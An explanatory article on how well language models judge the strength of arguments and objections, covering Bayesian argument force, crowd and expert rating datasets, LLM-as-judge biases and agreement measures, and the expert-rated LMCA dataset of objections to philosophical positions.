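# How well language models judge the strength of arguments and objections

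## What makes an argument strong, and how a judge of arguments can be tested

People increasingly use language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge text as well as produce it. A model can grade an essay, pick the better of two answers, estimate how badly an objection damages a philosophical position, or name the winner of a debate. AI developers use these judgments to compare their models and train new ones. One proposal for supervising very capable AI, called debate, would have two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

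A language model is much more useful as a judge of arguments if its verdicts depend on the reasons in a text rather than on fluency, length or a confident tone. Experimenters can test which of these affect the verdicts, but they need some account of what makes an argument strong and something to check the verdicts against.

### Arguments and objections

An argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives a similar definition. Philosophers call an argument deductively valid when its premises fully support its conclusion. For example, if all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, and no further information will change that.

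Most everyday arguments support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020) gives the example of hearing a car's engine run, which is a good reason to think that someone is in the car, though the car may be empty. The strength of this kind of support depends on the argument's content. "The drug is safe, because trials found no side effects" has the same form after one sloppy trial as after fifty careful ones, but it is a far better argument after the fifty.

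An objection, or critique, is an argument against a position, which can be any text or claim. Suppose the position is that speed cameras have made a town's roads safer, because crashes fell from 40 in 2022 to 25 in 2023. An opponent might answer that crashes rose on the roads that have cameras. That is a reason to deny the conclusion, which the philosopher John Pollock called a rebutting defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* also covers his other kind, the undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. For example, if the council installed the cameras only in 2024, the 2023 figures are not evidence that they work. This objection defeats the argument even if the cameras do make the roads safer. A rater who believes in speed cameras can easily miss this and mark the objection down because they think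 the conclusion is true.

### Strength, persuasiveness and writing

Here are two objections to the speed-camera argument.

> cameras wasnt even up til 2024, its in the councils own records. so how did they stop crashes in 2023

> The argument is thoughtfully presented, but it doesn't consider how the many factors that affect road safety interact.

The badly written objection is decisive if the records confirm it. The polished one doesn't name any factor or give a reason to think one matters here, so it would fit almost any argument about roads. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses a complaint about "nuanced complexities" as its example of wording that seems meaningful but isn't, unless the critic explains which complexities and why they are a problem.

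Someone who rates these two texts for "quality" could be scoring several things. Argument strength is how far an argument should move a well-informed reader's belief, while persuasiveness is how far it does move an actual audience. Writing quality is part of presentation, meaning the features of a text that leave its reasons unchanged, such as fluency, length, confidence and claimed authority. Authority is harder to classify because, as Hahn points out, the opinion of someone with relevant expertise is real evidence, since such a person is less likely to hold it if it is false. An unsupported claim that "experts agree" does not provide the same evidence.

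Persuasiveness is the easiest of these to measure, by asking people what they believe before and after they see the argument. But a persuasive argument is not always a strong one. Fallacies, for example, look like good arguments but are not. Social psychologists who study persuasion have often chosen their "strong" arguments by first trying them on a group of participants, and Hahn objects that this establishes only that the group found them strong. People seem to detect faulty reasoning fairly well in the laboratory. But in ordinary life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of us are poor at spotting a fallacy when it favours what we already believe or when we know little about the subject.

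### Evidential force in numbers

The word "should" in the definition of strength needs a standard behind it. One of the best-developed candidates comes from psychology. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, presented a theory on which an argument's strength depends on its content, and ran experiments on whether people's judgements of three classic fallacies respond to the factors that the theory picks out. The theory is Bayesian. It treats a belief as a probability and an argument as evidence that ought to change that probability according to Bayes' rule. For a claim C and a piece of evidence e, the rule is:

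P(C given e) = P(e given C) × P(C) / (P(e given C) × P(C) + P(e given not-C) × P(not-C))

Odds make the arithmetic easier. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and Bayes' rule then reduces to one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(e given C) / P(e given not-C)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

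Suppose the cameras did go up in time after all, and a reader is 80% sure they cut crashes, which is odds of 4:1. An objector reports that crashes fell just as steeply in the next town, which has no cameras. The reader thinks this is three times as likely if the cameras did nothing as it is if they worked, so the likelihood ratio for the cameras working is one third. Multiplying the odds by one third gives 4:3, so the reader's confidence that the cameras cut crashes drops from 80% to 4/7, or about 57%.

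A reader who started at 50% would end at 25%, and one who started at 95% would end at about 86%. Belief falls by 25 points in the first case and 9 in the second, though the same objection has cut both readers' odds to a third. For this reason, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, distinguish how convinced a reader ends up from the change the argument produces, which they call its force. Two people with very different starting beliefs can then agree on which of two objections is stronger, as long as they agree about the evidence itself.

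The same arithmetic applies to several kinds of bad argument. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid but has no force, because it leaves belief unchanged. The polished objection about nuanced complexities also has no force. Anyone could write it whether or not the cameras worked, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Padding an objection should not strengthen it. Repeating the report from the next town in different words should leave the odds unchanged, while a second, independent piece of evidence with the same force would take them to 4 to 9, or about 31%.

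Critics in the study of argumentation object that people can rarely attach exact numbers to their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers need only be as precise as the problem requires, and that one can vary them to see whether the result holds. In the speed-camera case, evidence twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true would lower the reader's confidence to 67%, and evidence four times as likely would lower it to 50%. The exact figure hardly matters, because the objection weakens the claim substantially in both cases.

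That answer works when people can roughly agree on the likelihoods, but in philosophy they often can't. Many people feel that it would be wrong to kill one person to save five. Opponents of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, count this feeling as evidence against it. How strong that evidence is depends partly on how probable the feeling would be if utilitarianism were true. There is no record of past cases to consult, and a utilitarian and an opponent will estimate this probability differently for reasons that are themselves part of the dispute. Each can still use Bayes' rule to work out what follows from their own assumptions, but the rule doesn't give them a shared standard for marking the argument.

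Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when nobody has access to the right answer or to an agreed method for finding it, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. They propose rating the arguments rather than the conclusions. Their thesis is that rating arguments is easier and less subjective, especially when the rater can see exactly what an objection is answering. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when quantities of welfare are infinite is a sensible reply to someone who states the theory without limits, but nearly irrelevant to someone who has restricted it to finite cases. A utilitarian and an opponent could both accept that. The thesis is plausible, and it can be tested by checking whether expert raters converge.

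### Asking a model for a verdict

A model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or decides between texts. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The experimenter gives the model an instruction and one or more texts, and gets back a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes two basic methods, scoring a single text and choosing the better of two. With either method, the experimenter may add a rubric (a written list of criteria), a few examples with correct verdicts, or a reference answer.

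Scores are necessary when the absolute level of quality matters, as in marking coursework or deciding whether an objection is any good. But they depend on the scale and tend to cluster. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a model scored most academic papers 6 or 7, while head-to-head comparisons identified more of the highly cited papers. The 2026 paper also tested both methods against human scores, and the advantage of comparison disappeared after a correction for where each method placed its scores on the scale. Scoring had ranked the papers about as well as comparison, but had put them in the wrong places on the scale.

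When a judge compares two texts, their order can sway its choice, and a judge that must name a winner will name one even when the texts are equally strong. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) covers more than 10,000 judgements, with each question repeated 50 times. Its judges confidently declared winners between texts whose separate scores were statistically indistinguishable. About 45% of the variation in scores came from the same judge giving different scores on different occasions. The paper estimates that a single run of 100 comparisons will contain about 14 wrong outcomes, and that taking the majority of 11 runs reduces this to about 5.

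Repeating a test corrects only for random error. A judge that always prefers the longer text gives the same verdict every time, so repeating the test won't reveal its bias. To detect the bias, the experimenter needs an independent verdict to compare with the judge's.

### Four yardsticks

**Expert ratings.** People who know the subject read each argument and rate it. This is probably the best available standard for conceptual questions, because an expert can notice that an objection rests on a misreading or that the position already accounts for it. But experts are few and slow, and they disagree. They may also share the assumptions of their field, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

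**Crowd ratings.** Many untrained people each give a quick judgement, and the experimenter averages them. In one widely used collection, which *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) examines, 15 to 17 people said whether a short argument was adequate for a debate speech, and the share who said yes became its "strength". An argument that everybody finds barely adequate therefore gets the top score. Averaging removes individual quirks but not the weaknesses the raters share, so the result is closer to persuasiveness than to strength.

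Logicians have devised rules for working out which arguments survive, given a map of which ones defeat which. *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons, 2025) states Pollock's rule that an argument is undefeated exactly when everything it directly rests on is undefeated and every argument that defeats it is itself defeated. Suppose someone answers the objection about the 2024 installation date by showing that the date is a clerical error. Nothing defeats this reply, so the objection is defeated and the original argument is undefeated again. Applying the rule requires no personal judgment, which makes it a clean test of whether a judge can follow the structure of a dispute. It doesn't test whether the reply about the clerical error is any good, because somebody had to decide that before drawing the map.

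A judge can be tested on questions with a **known right answer**. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, a model judge marks a student's solution to a mathematics problem against a reference answer. In debate experiments, the judge is typically given arguments for two answers, one of them correct, and the experimenter counts how often it picks the correct one. Only this kind of test compares verdicts directly with the truth. It is a weaker test of how well the judge assesses arguments, because people can argue badly for true conclusions, and a judge that can already answer the question will do well without weighing the arguments. It can't be used for conceptual questions.

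The most important problem with testing a judge against human ratings is that the judge can score well by sharing the raters' biases. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) notes that researchers often measure how good a model judge is by how well it correlates with human preferences. Suppose human raters compare 100 pairs of arguments, choosing the stronger argument in 80 pairs and the more fluent but weaker one in 20. A judge with exactly the same taste for fluency will agree with them on all 100 pairs, while a judge that never makes a mistake will agree on only 80 and look worse. This is plausible because language models learn from human writing and often from human preferences as well. High agreement therefore shows that a model judges as the raters do, but it is evidence that the model judges argument strength well only to the extent that there is separate reason to trust the raters.

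Experimenters mostly report agreement as a correlation or as kappa. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no such relationship. Kappa measures how often two raters give the same verdict beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. If raters agree on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

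Correlation and raw agreement can both make a judge look better than it is. A judge that rates every objection 0.3 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 can still have a correlation of 1 with the experts. If the experts consider nine in ten objections weak, a judge that calls every objection weak will agree with them 90% of the time, but its kappa will be zero.

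## Matching human ratings of short arguments

Crowd ratings are cheap enough to collect by the thousand. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers built several large collections of them to train the simpler programs of the time to predict which arguments people would rate highly. Researchers now use the same collections to test language models. The meaning of a good score depends on the question the raters answered.

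### What the raters had to decide

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, showed raters two arguments for the same side of the same question and asked which was more convincing, or whether the two were equal. They used pairs because they worried that a score for a single argument would mostly reflect the rater's own beliefs. The arguments were comments of 10 to 110 words from two debate websites. Five crowd workers judged each of the 16,927 pairs and had to give a short reason. Habernal and Gurevych told the workers to be objective and not to judge whether the claim was true.

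One pair of arguments was about compulsory physical education. One writer claimed that 112,000 people had died "in the year 2011 so far" for lack of exercise. The other wrote that some children understand nothing except physical education, "especially rich children of rich parents". Four of the five workers preferred the comment about deaths, one of them because it used statistics. The fifth called it a tie because neither writer had cited any evidence. The fifth worker had a point, because an unsourced number may well persuade people but should sway careful readers only as far as they have reason to trust it.

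A year later, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, objected that these verdicts really measured persuasive effect. They surveyed the theories of good argument since Aristotle and divided quality into three dimensions:

- **Logical quality**, or cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.
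- **Rhetorical quality**, or effectiveness: the text persuades its audience.
- **Dialectical quality**, or reasonableness: the text helps to resolve the disagreement, which includes answering the objections one could expect.

Cogency is close to argument strength, and effectiveness is close to persuasiveness. Three of the researchers rated 320 of the 2016 arguments from 1 to 3 on each dimension, on eleven components such as clarity and emotional appeal, and on overall quality. Their scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Clarity correlated much more weakly with cogency (0.41) and effectiveness (0.35).

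The correlation may arise because comments with good reasons were more persuasive, or because raters formed one overall impression of each comment and based several ratings on it. Telling these explanations apart would take texts with good reasons but poor writing, or the reverse, like the two speed-camera objections in the previous section.

The experts also found the task hard. In a trial with seven raters, agreement was at most 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. The group then discussed the results and rewrote the guidelines. In the main study, the two raters who agreed most reached 0.51 on overall quality. All three raters gave the same overall score to 44% of the texts. At least two of the three agreed on 94%, compared with the 78% expected if they had each picked at random from three scores.

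IBM researchers were building a service that assembles a speech from many people's contributions, and they needed ratings to find the usable ones. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words. They asked crowd workers to set aside their own opinion and say whether they would recommend each argument, as written, to a friend preparing a speech. An argument's score was the share of workers who said yes. They also showed workers pairs of arguments and asked which one most people would prefer, a question only about persuasiveness.

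Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, then put the speech question to ten workers for each of 30,497 arguments, none longer than 210 characters. They gave more weight to workers who tended to agree with others. "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" received the top score of 1, while "we should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education" scored 0.05. Each argument gives a single undeveloped reason, and the most obvious difference between them is the quality of the English. It was sensible to rate the second one lower, because nobody would want to read it out in a speech, but a rating that drops because of a misspelling partly measures presentation.

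Individual workers agreed little about which arguments were usable, with an average kappa of 0.10 in the 2019 collection and 0.12 in the larger one. They agreed much more about which side an argument supported (0.69 and 0.83), so careless reading doesn't explain the disagreement. Agreement was also higher when workers compared two arguments (0.42), partly because Toledo and colleagues used only pairs whose separate scores differed by at least 0.2.

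Workers' choices between pairs of arguments were also largely consistent. When they preferred A to B and B to C, they preferred A to C in 96% of the cases that Toledo and colleagues could check. This makes it reasonable to rank the arguments in a single list, though the ranking may not reflect their strength.

### Twelve models choosing between arguments

Rescala and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, tested whether models could predict which side of an online debate voters had found more convincing. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked separately about logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. They used Gienapp and colleagues' 2020 collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from an online debate site. Crowd workers had compared 13,952 pairs of these arguments on the three dimensions,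 with only one worker per pair.

The experimenters gave the same pairs to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model had to say which argument was, for example, "logically stronger", and could answer only A, B or Tie. The experimenters tried three sets of instructions: the question alone, the question with three solved examples, and the question with a list of criteria and a request to think step by step. Even when asked to think step by step, the models had to reply with only a label and couldn't write out any reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning helps.

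To turn thousands of choices into a ranking, Ocampo and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each argument i a positive score s_i and sets the probability that it beats argument j at:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The odds that one argument beats another equal the ratio of their scores. An argument with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 at odds of 3:1, or in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of comparisons. This lets the method rank arguments that nobody has compared directly. If the argument with a score of 1 has 2:1 odds of beating a third argument, the third must have a score of 0.5, and the top argument should beat it at odds of 6:1, or 86% of the time. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Ocampo and colleagues counted a tie as one win for each side.

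Each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons on average, so one worker's odd choice has a limited effect on its rank. But the method assumes that every argument has one fixed score on each dimension, regardless of who reads it.

Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, given the solved examples, was the best of the 12. The table compares its verdicts with the crowd workers' and includes two strategies that ignore the arguments.

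| Dimension | Llama agrees with the worker | Always answering A | Random answers | Correlation between Llama's ranking and the crowd's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | 53.0% | 48.3% | 35.6% | 0.47 |
| Rhetorical | 52.8% | 45.6% | 35.7% | 0.48 |
| Dialectical | 53.0% | 46.8% | 36.1% | 0.47 |

The best model beat the strategy of always naming the first argument by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.49 and calls it moderate, but this can't be on the usual kappa scale, because random answers score 0.29 instead of about zero. By the paper's counts for logical quality, the workers answered A, B and Tie in 44.6%, 41.0% and 14.4% of cases, and Llama did so in 64.7%, 31.4% and 3.8%. At these rates, they would agree 42.3% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 53.0% of the time, so the usual kappa is (0.530 − 0.423) / (1 − 0.423), or about 0.19, which is low.

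Part of the problem is that Llama hardly ever declared a tie, while the workers did so in 14% to 18% of comparisons. But even if it got all of those ties wrong, it agreed with the worker on only 62% to 64% of the pairs in which the worker named a winner, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Llama's rankings look better than its single verdicts. Their correlation of 0.47 with the crowd's ranking is well above the 0.07 to 0.13 that comes from always answering A, so Llama's choices contain information about which arguments the crowd preferred. For some other models, the raw agreement rate didn't show that they had failed completely. Mistral-22B picked the second argument in about 90% of pairs when given no examples. It still agreed with the crowd 43% of the time, but its ranking correlated slightly negatively with the crowd's (−0.09).

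Llama scored almost the same on all three dimensions, and Ocampo and colleagues infer that none is harder to assess than the others. The scores could equally be similar because neither the crowd nor the model distinguished between the dimensions. Even the experts of 2017, who had detailed guidelines, barely managed to. The instructions never told the models to ignore the other dimensions, and Ocampo and colleagues concede that a model asked about logic might reward confident phrasing.

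### Stable verdicts

Each model judged every pair three times. Mistral-22B with solved examples gave the same answer in all three runs for only 35% of pairs. The paper's summary says that different labels came up in at most 7.75% of cases, but that figure, which comes from the same model and setup, counts only pairs that received three different answers.

Most of the other models were far more consistent. Llama with examples repeated its verdicts on all 13,952 pairs across the three runs, and so did several small models. Perfect repetition is odd, because the experimenters used a setting at which models choose their words partly at random. It would be expected if all three runs started from the same random seed, so it may be weak evidence of how firm the verdicts are.

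A model's judgments can be stable and still very poor. When given the criteria and asked to think step by step, Mistral-7B never changed an answer, but it called 92% of the logical comparisons a tie. Across the three dimensions, it agreed with the crowd 22% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Large models' rankings also matched each other much more closely than they matched people's. The rankings from Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, had a correlation of about 0.83. One explanation is that both models rank the arguments sensibly and ratings from single crowd workers add noise. Another is that the models learned the same preferences from similar training text. Ocampo and colleagues suggest combining different models to get a better judge, which would help with errors the models make independently but not with preferences they share.

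### ArgBench and the middle label

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tests models much more broadly, running 11 of them on 46 tasks made by putting 33 existing datasets into one format. The tasks range from finding the premises in a court judgment to writing counterarguments. The nine tasks about argument quality include comparisons from the larger IBM collection and the arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues rated.

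The benchmark scores these nine tasks by macro F1. For each possible label, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve the label receive it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It ranges from 0 to 1.

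The best average on the quality tasks was 0.48, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with solved examples. The same model scored 0.66 on tasks about an argument's perspective, such as which side it takes. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that quality is the hardest skill for models, and the best quality score is not far above what random answers would get. Five of the nine quality tasks have two labels, three have three and one has six, so random answers would average about 0.41 if the labels within each task were equally common, and somewhat less if they weren't.

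On the expert-rated arguments from 2017, models had to rate each argument low, average or high. GPT-4.1 scored 0.50. Qwen3-32b, a smaller open-weight model, matched it when given solved examples, while Llama 3.3 scored between 0.36 and 0.43 depending on the instructions. Guessing would score at most about 0.33, so the models showed some skill. The IBM comparisons show less sign of skill. The three models with detailed results (Llama, Qwen3-32b and Mistral-22b) scored between 0.42 and 0.55, and guessing would score about 0.5.

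In the error analysis, Mistral-22b gave the middle label in 1,666 of 2,000 cases (83%) on the two rating tasks. Ajjour and colleagues suspect that it was picking the safe option. When the model had to label one argument as better or worse than another, with no middle option, it chose "better" 89% of the time.

The middle score, which meant that emotion neither helped nor hurt an argument much, is a safe guess for emotional appeal because 235 of the 304 texts that all three experts accepted as arguments got it. A judge that always answered "average" would therefore match the experts on 77% of the texts. Its macro F1 would be only 0.29, because its F1 on each of the other two labels would be zero. On cogency, where the experts' most common score was the lowest one, the same judge would be right 43% of the time and would rate half of the arguments too highly.

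Training the models on these ratings had limited success. The best score after training on the expert-rated arguments was 0.56, and DeepSeek-R1-32b reached the same score after training on the benchmark's other tasks. This may be because 320 texts are too few to learn from, or because the ratings are too inconsistent for any model to predict much better.

### How far disagreement excuses the models

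Low scores on these tests partly reflect disagreement among the raters. When raters disagree, no judge can agree with all of them, so even a perfect predictor of public opinion would score below the maximum.

The larger IBM collection gives enough information to estimate how far short. Gretz and colleagues split the ten workers for each argument into two groups of five, and the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.42. Treat a group's score as the view that an unlimited crowd would settle on, plus random noise. Let V be the variance (a measure of spread) of the settled view across arguments, and N the variance of the noise in a score from five workers. The correlation between the two groups is then:

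V / (V + N) = 0.42

This makes N about 1.38 times V. Using all ten workers halves the noise, to 0.69 times V. A model that knew the settled view exactly would then have a correlation with the published scores of:

√(V / (V + 0.69V)) = √0.59 ≈ 0.77

So the highest score any model could be expected to reach on this collection is 0.77. This figure is approximate because it assumes that the noise in the two groups is independent. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.83 for the 2019 collection, where groups of at least seven workers had a correlation of 0.53.

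Ocampo and colleagues had only one worker judge each pair, so nobody can calculate a ceiling for their experiment in this way. The IBM pairs allow a rough estimate. With two equally likely answers, a kappa of 0.42 means that two workers agree 71% of the time. If each worker gives the crowd's usual answer with the same probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, and p is about 0.82. A model that always gave the usual answer would therefore match a single worker 82% of the time, while Llama did so at most 64% of the time. But IBM chose pairs with a fairly clear winner, and Ocampo's pairs may have been harder, which would lower the ceiling. Noise probably explains much of Llama's low agreement, though it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

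The newest models in either paper date from 2025, so the strongest current models may come much closer to the ceiling.

Even a model that matched the human ratings would have shown only that it can predict how crowd workers rate arguments, including any dislike of bad spelling they share. It would probably give a low score to the speed-camera objection, which is badly spelled but potentially decisive.

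Another limit is that the texts are short. In 36 words a writer can give a reason but can seldom support it or answer an objection, so a rater has little to judge besides plausibility and wording. The web comments are longer, but they also rarely answer objections. The 2017 experts scored 304 of them on how well they answered the objections one could expect, and gave 231 the lowest score and only one the highest.

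The most important limitation of these collections for judging objections is that raters saw only a topic and an argument about it, never a detailed position and an objection to it. To test whether a judge can tell if an objection applies to a position, raters need to see that position, as the experts did for LMCA, a dataset of rated objections built by Cooper and colleagues.

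## How experts rated objections to philosophical positions

The positions in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset range from a single line to essays of many pages, according to the researchers' release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. They cover moral philosophy, philosophy of mind, decision theory (the study of rational choice), AI safety and politics. Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Most of the others came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, language models or the researchers themselves.

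The September 2025 paper describes 951 rated objections to 442 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had 1,461 objections to 560 positions in August 2026.

Language models wrote 478 of the original 951 objections. The researchers had models write a large number, asked the best model judges to rate them, and looked for the ones on which the judges disagreed. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final choice by hand. This gave them many hard cases, but it means the share of bad objections in LMCA can't be used to estimate the share in ordinary debate. The model-written objections are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognising from the style who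 wrote each objection.

### Why rate arguments at all

Cooper and colleagues claim that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet the two sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is limited evidence, because two philosophers can agree that an argument deserves a chapter but disagree about whether it succeeds.

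Several of the raters' disagreements arose because a position lacked background that would have shown what its author already knew or accepted. This supports the related claim that context makes an argument easier to rate.

The researchers also assume that narrow questions, such as how important the attacked claim is to the position, are sometimes easier to answer than how good an objection is overall. The evidence for this is mixed. The raters found the narrow questions helpful, but their answers to two of them differed so much that the researchers compare only the product of the two scores.

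The last premise is that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions. The support offered is that people usually construct and consider arguments when they want to answer a philosophical question, which shows that they expect arguments to help. But philosophers have argued about free will for centuries without settling it, which supports the first premise but counts somewhat against this one. Arguments may still help by eliminating the worst versions of a view. LMCA can't show whether the premise is true because it contains no conclusions known to be right, but it could be a good test of how well models judge arguments even if the premise were false.

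### Seven scores

Raters score each objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater scores |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | The share of the objection that is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | The share that contributes nothing to the argument |
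| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have close to numerical definitions. Suppose someone argues that a town will probably get a new bridge because either the council or the national government will pay, and gives each an independent 50% chance of paying. The chance that at least one pays is 75%. If the council certainly won't pay, the chance drops to 50%, which is a third lower. An objection aimed only at the council's money therefore has a centrality of 1/3. (The sum comes from LMCA's rubric, which has letters in place of the bridge.)

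Strength depends on how well the attack works. If the objection halves the chance that the council will pay, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two scores gives 1/6, and reducing 75% by a sixth gives 62.5%. That is also the chance that at least one of them pays if the council has a 25% chance of paying.

The product of centrality and strength is the fraction by which the objection should reduce the belief of someone who had found the position compelling. Adding an attack that fails doesn't change this product. Suppose the objector proves that the council won't pay, then also disputes the government's funding, without success. The objection now attacks everything the position rests on, so its centrality is 1, but its strength falls to 1/3 and the product remains 1/3.

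This measure differs somewhat from the Bayesian measure of force in the first section. A product of 0.25 lowers a reader's belief from 80% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by 0.375. It lowers a 95% belief to about 71%, which multiplies the odds by about 0.13 and so requires much stronger evidence. The rubric has every rater imagine a reader who finds the position compelling, which partly deals with this problem, but it doesn't specify how confident that reader is. This ambiguity doesn't affect which of two objections to the same position is stronger, because for any given starting belief, a larger product means a larger drop in the odds.

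### One objection, two ways to divide the score

One position in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. One of several advantages given is that voters can express their views honestly without voting strategically. In the objection, Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C, so her most natural vote is for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she should vote only for A, which means that approval voting does force people to think strategically.

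Four experts scored this objection.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Lukas Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden seem to disagree about both centrality and strength, but multiplying each person's two ratings gives almost the same result. One likely explanation is that they described the objection's target differently. The objection only partly succeeds against the whole claim that approval voting lets people express themselves, which is a large part of the position. It succeeds almost completely against the narrower claim that voters needn't be strategic. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the position loses about a third of its support either way.

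To choose the overall score, raters start from this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. Good writing and insight might raise a middling objection's score from 0.5 to 0.6. A perfect refutation in unclear, rambling and mistaken text might get 0.5 instead of 1. The overall score, which is the one researchers most often compare with a model's ratings, therefore reflects more than argument strength.

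### What earns an objection no credit

Several rules in the rubric stop an objection from scoring well merely because it sounds impressive. One is that an appeal to authority adds nothing to an objection's strength. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind is not purely physical, the reply that most philosophers reject dualism has a strength of 0 unless it also gives their reasons. This is stricter than the Bayesian account, which treats the opinion of real experts as evidence. The rule makes sense in a test of whether a judge can assess reasons, but a reader could rationally be moved by an objection that LMCA's raters score at 0.

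Disagreement without a reason also scores low. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that 10% of people is not many, and the objection is that 10% is quite a lot. The complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" should generally get zero too, because it doesn't identify a flaw. Objecting that a particular claim is unjustified earns a little more, especially if the claim is obviously suspect, but arguing that the claim is false usually earns much more.

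An objection can be true and specific to the topic and still be "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position already knows it. Suppose the position recommends a policy because of one advantage, and the objector replies that the policy could have downsides but doesn't name any. Everyone knows this about policies, so the objection's strength should probably be 0. The same reply would count for more against someone who claimed that any policy with this advantage is worth pursuing, since that person seems to have overlooked the possibility of downsides. But raters must not mark an objection down just because they had already thought of it.

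Adding a false claim to a good objection lowers its correctness but usually not its strength. For example, an opponent of speed cameras might show that the council installed them after the crashes fell, then add the false claim that cameras have increased crashes everywhere else. The point about the date is still as damaging as before. Even an objection with 90% wrong arguments and one right one should generally get the same product as the right argument alone, unless the additions change what the original point means.

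Tone does not affect the strength score, so "this is wrong for these reasons" and "this may not hold for these reasons" score the same if the reasons are the same. Clarity depends on whether a reader can work out the meaning with some effort, so a dense but rigorous proof can score 1. The badly spelled objection about the cameras should therefore lose little or nothing for its spelling.

Other rules cover objections that misread a position or refute only one reading of it. Suppose someone argues that perfect memory makes AI systems potentially dangerous, and an objector describes a harmless system that remembers a great deal. The example may well refute the claim that memory always makes a system dangerous, so its strength can be fairly high. But the person never made that claim, so the objection's centrality is very low. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible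 reading on which the objection does worst. An objection that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings should therefore get a very low score.

That last rule is demanding, and an ordinary reader or a model judge that hasn't been given the rule might reasonably give the objection half marks. A model's ratings can therefore differ from the experts' because it applied a different standard or because it made a mistake about the argument.

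### Making the ratings

Rating a short objection to a short position took 5 to 15 minutes on average, though some took more than half an hour, according to the release note. Raters normally couldn't see who or what had written the objection, though they could for some early ratings. Even when the author was hidden, they could often recognise a model's style. They made their first ratings without seeing anyone else's.

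When two experts gave very different scores, they discussed the case. An expert who had missed something, such as a possible reading of the position, could add a new rating with an explanation, and the original stayed in the dataset. Cooper also looked again at the cases where she disagreed most with the best model judges. This probably corrected some mistakes, but it could only catch those the models didn't also make, and it may have moved the published ratings slightly towards the models' ratings.

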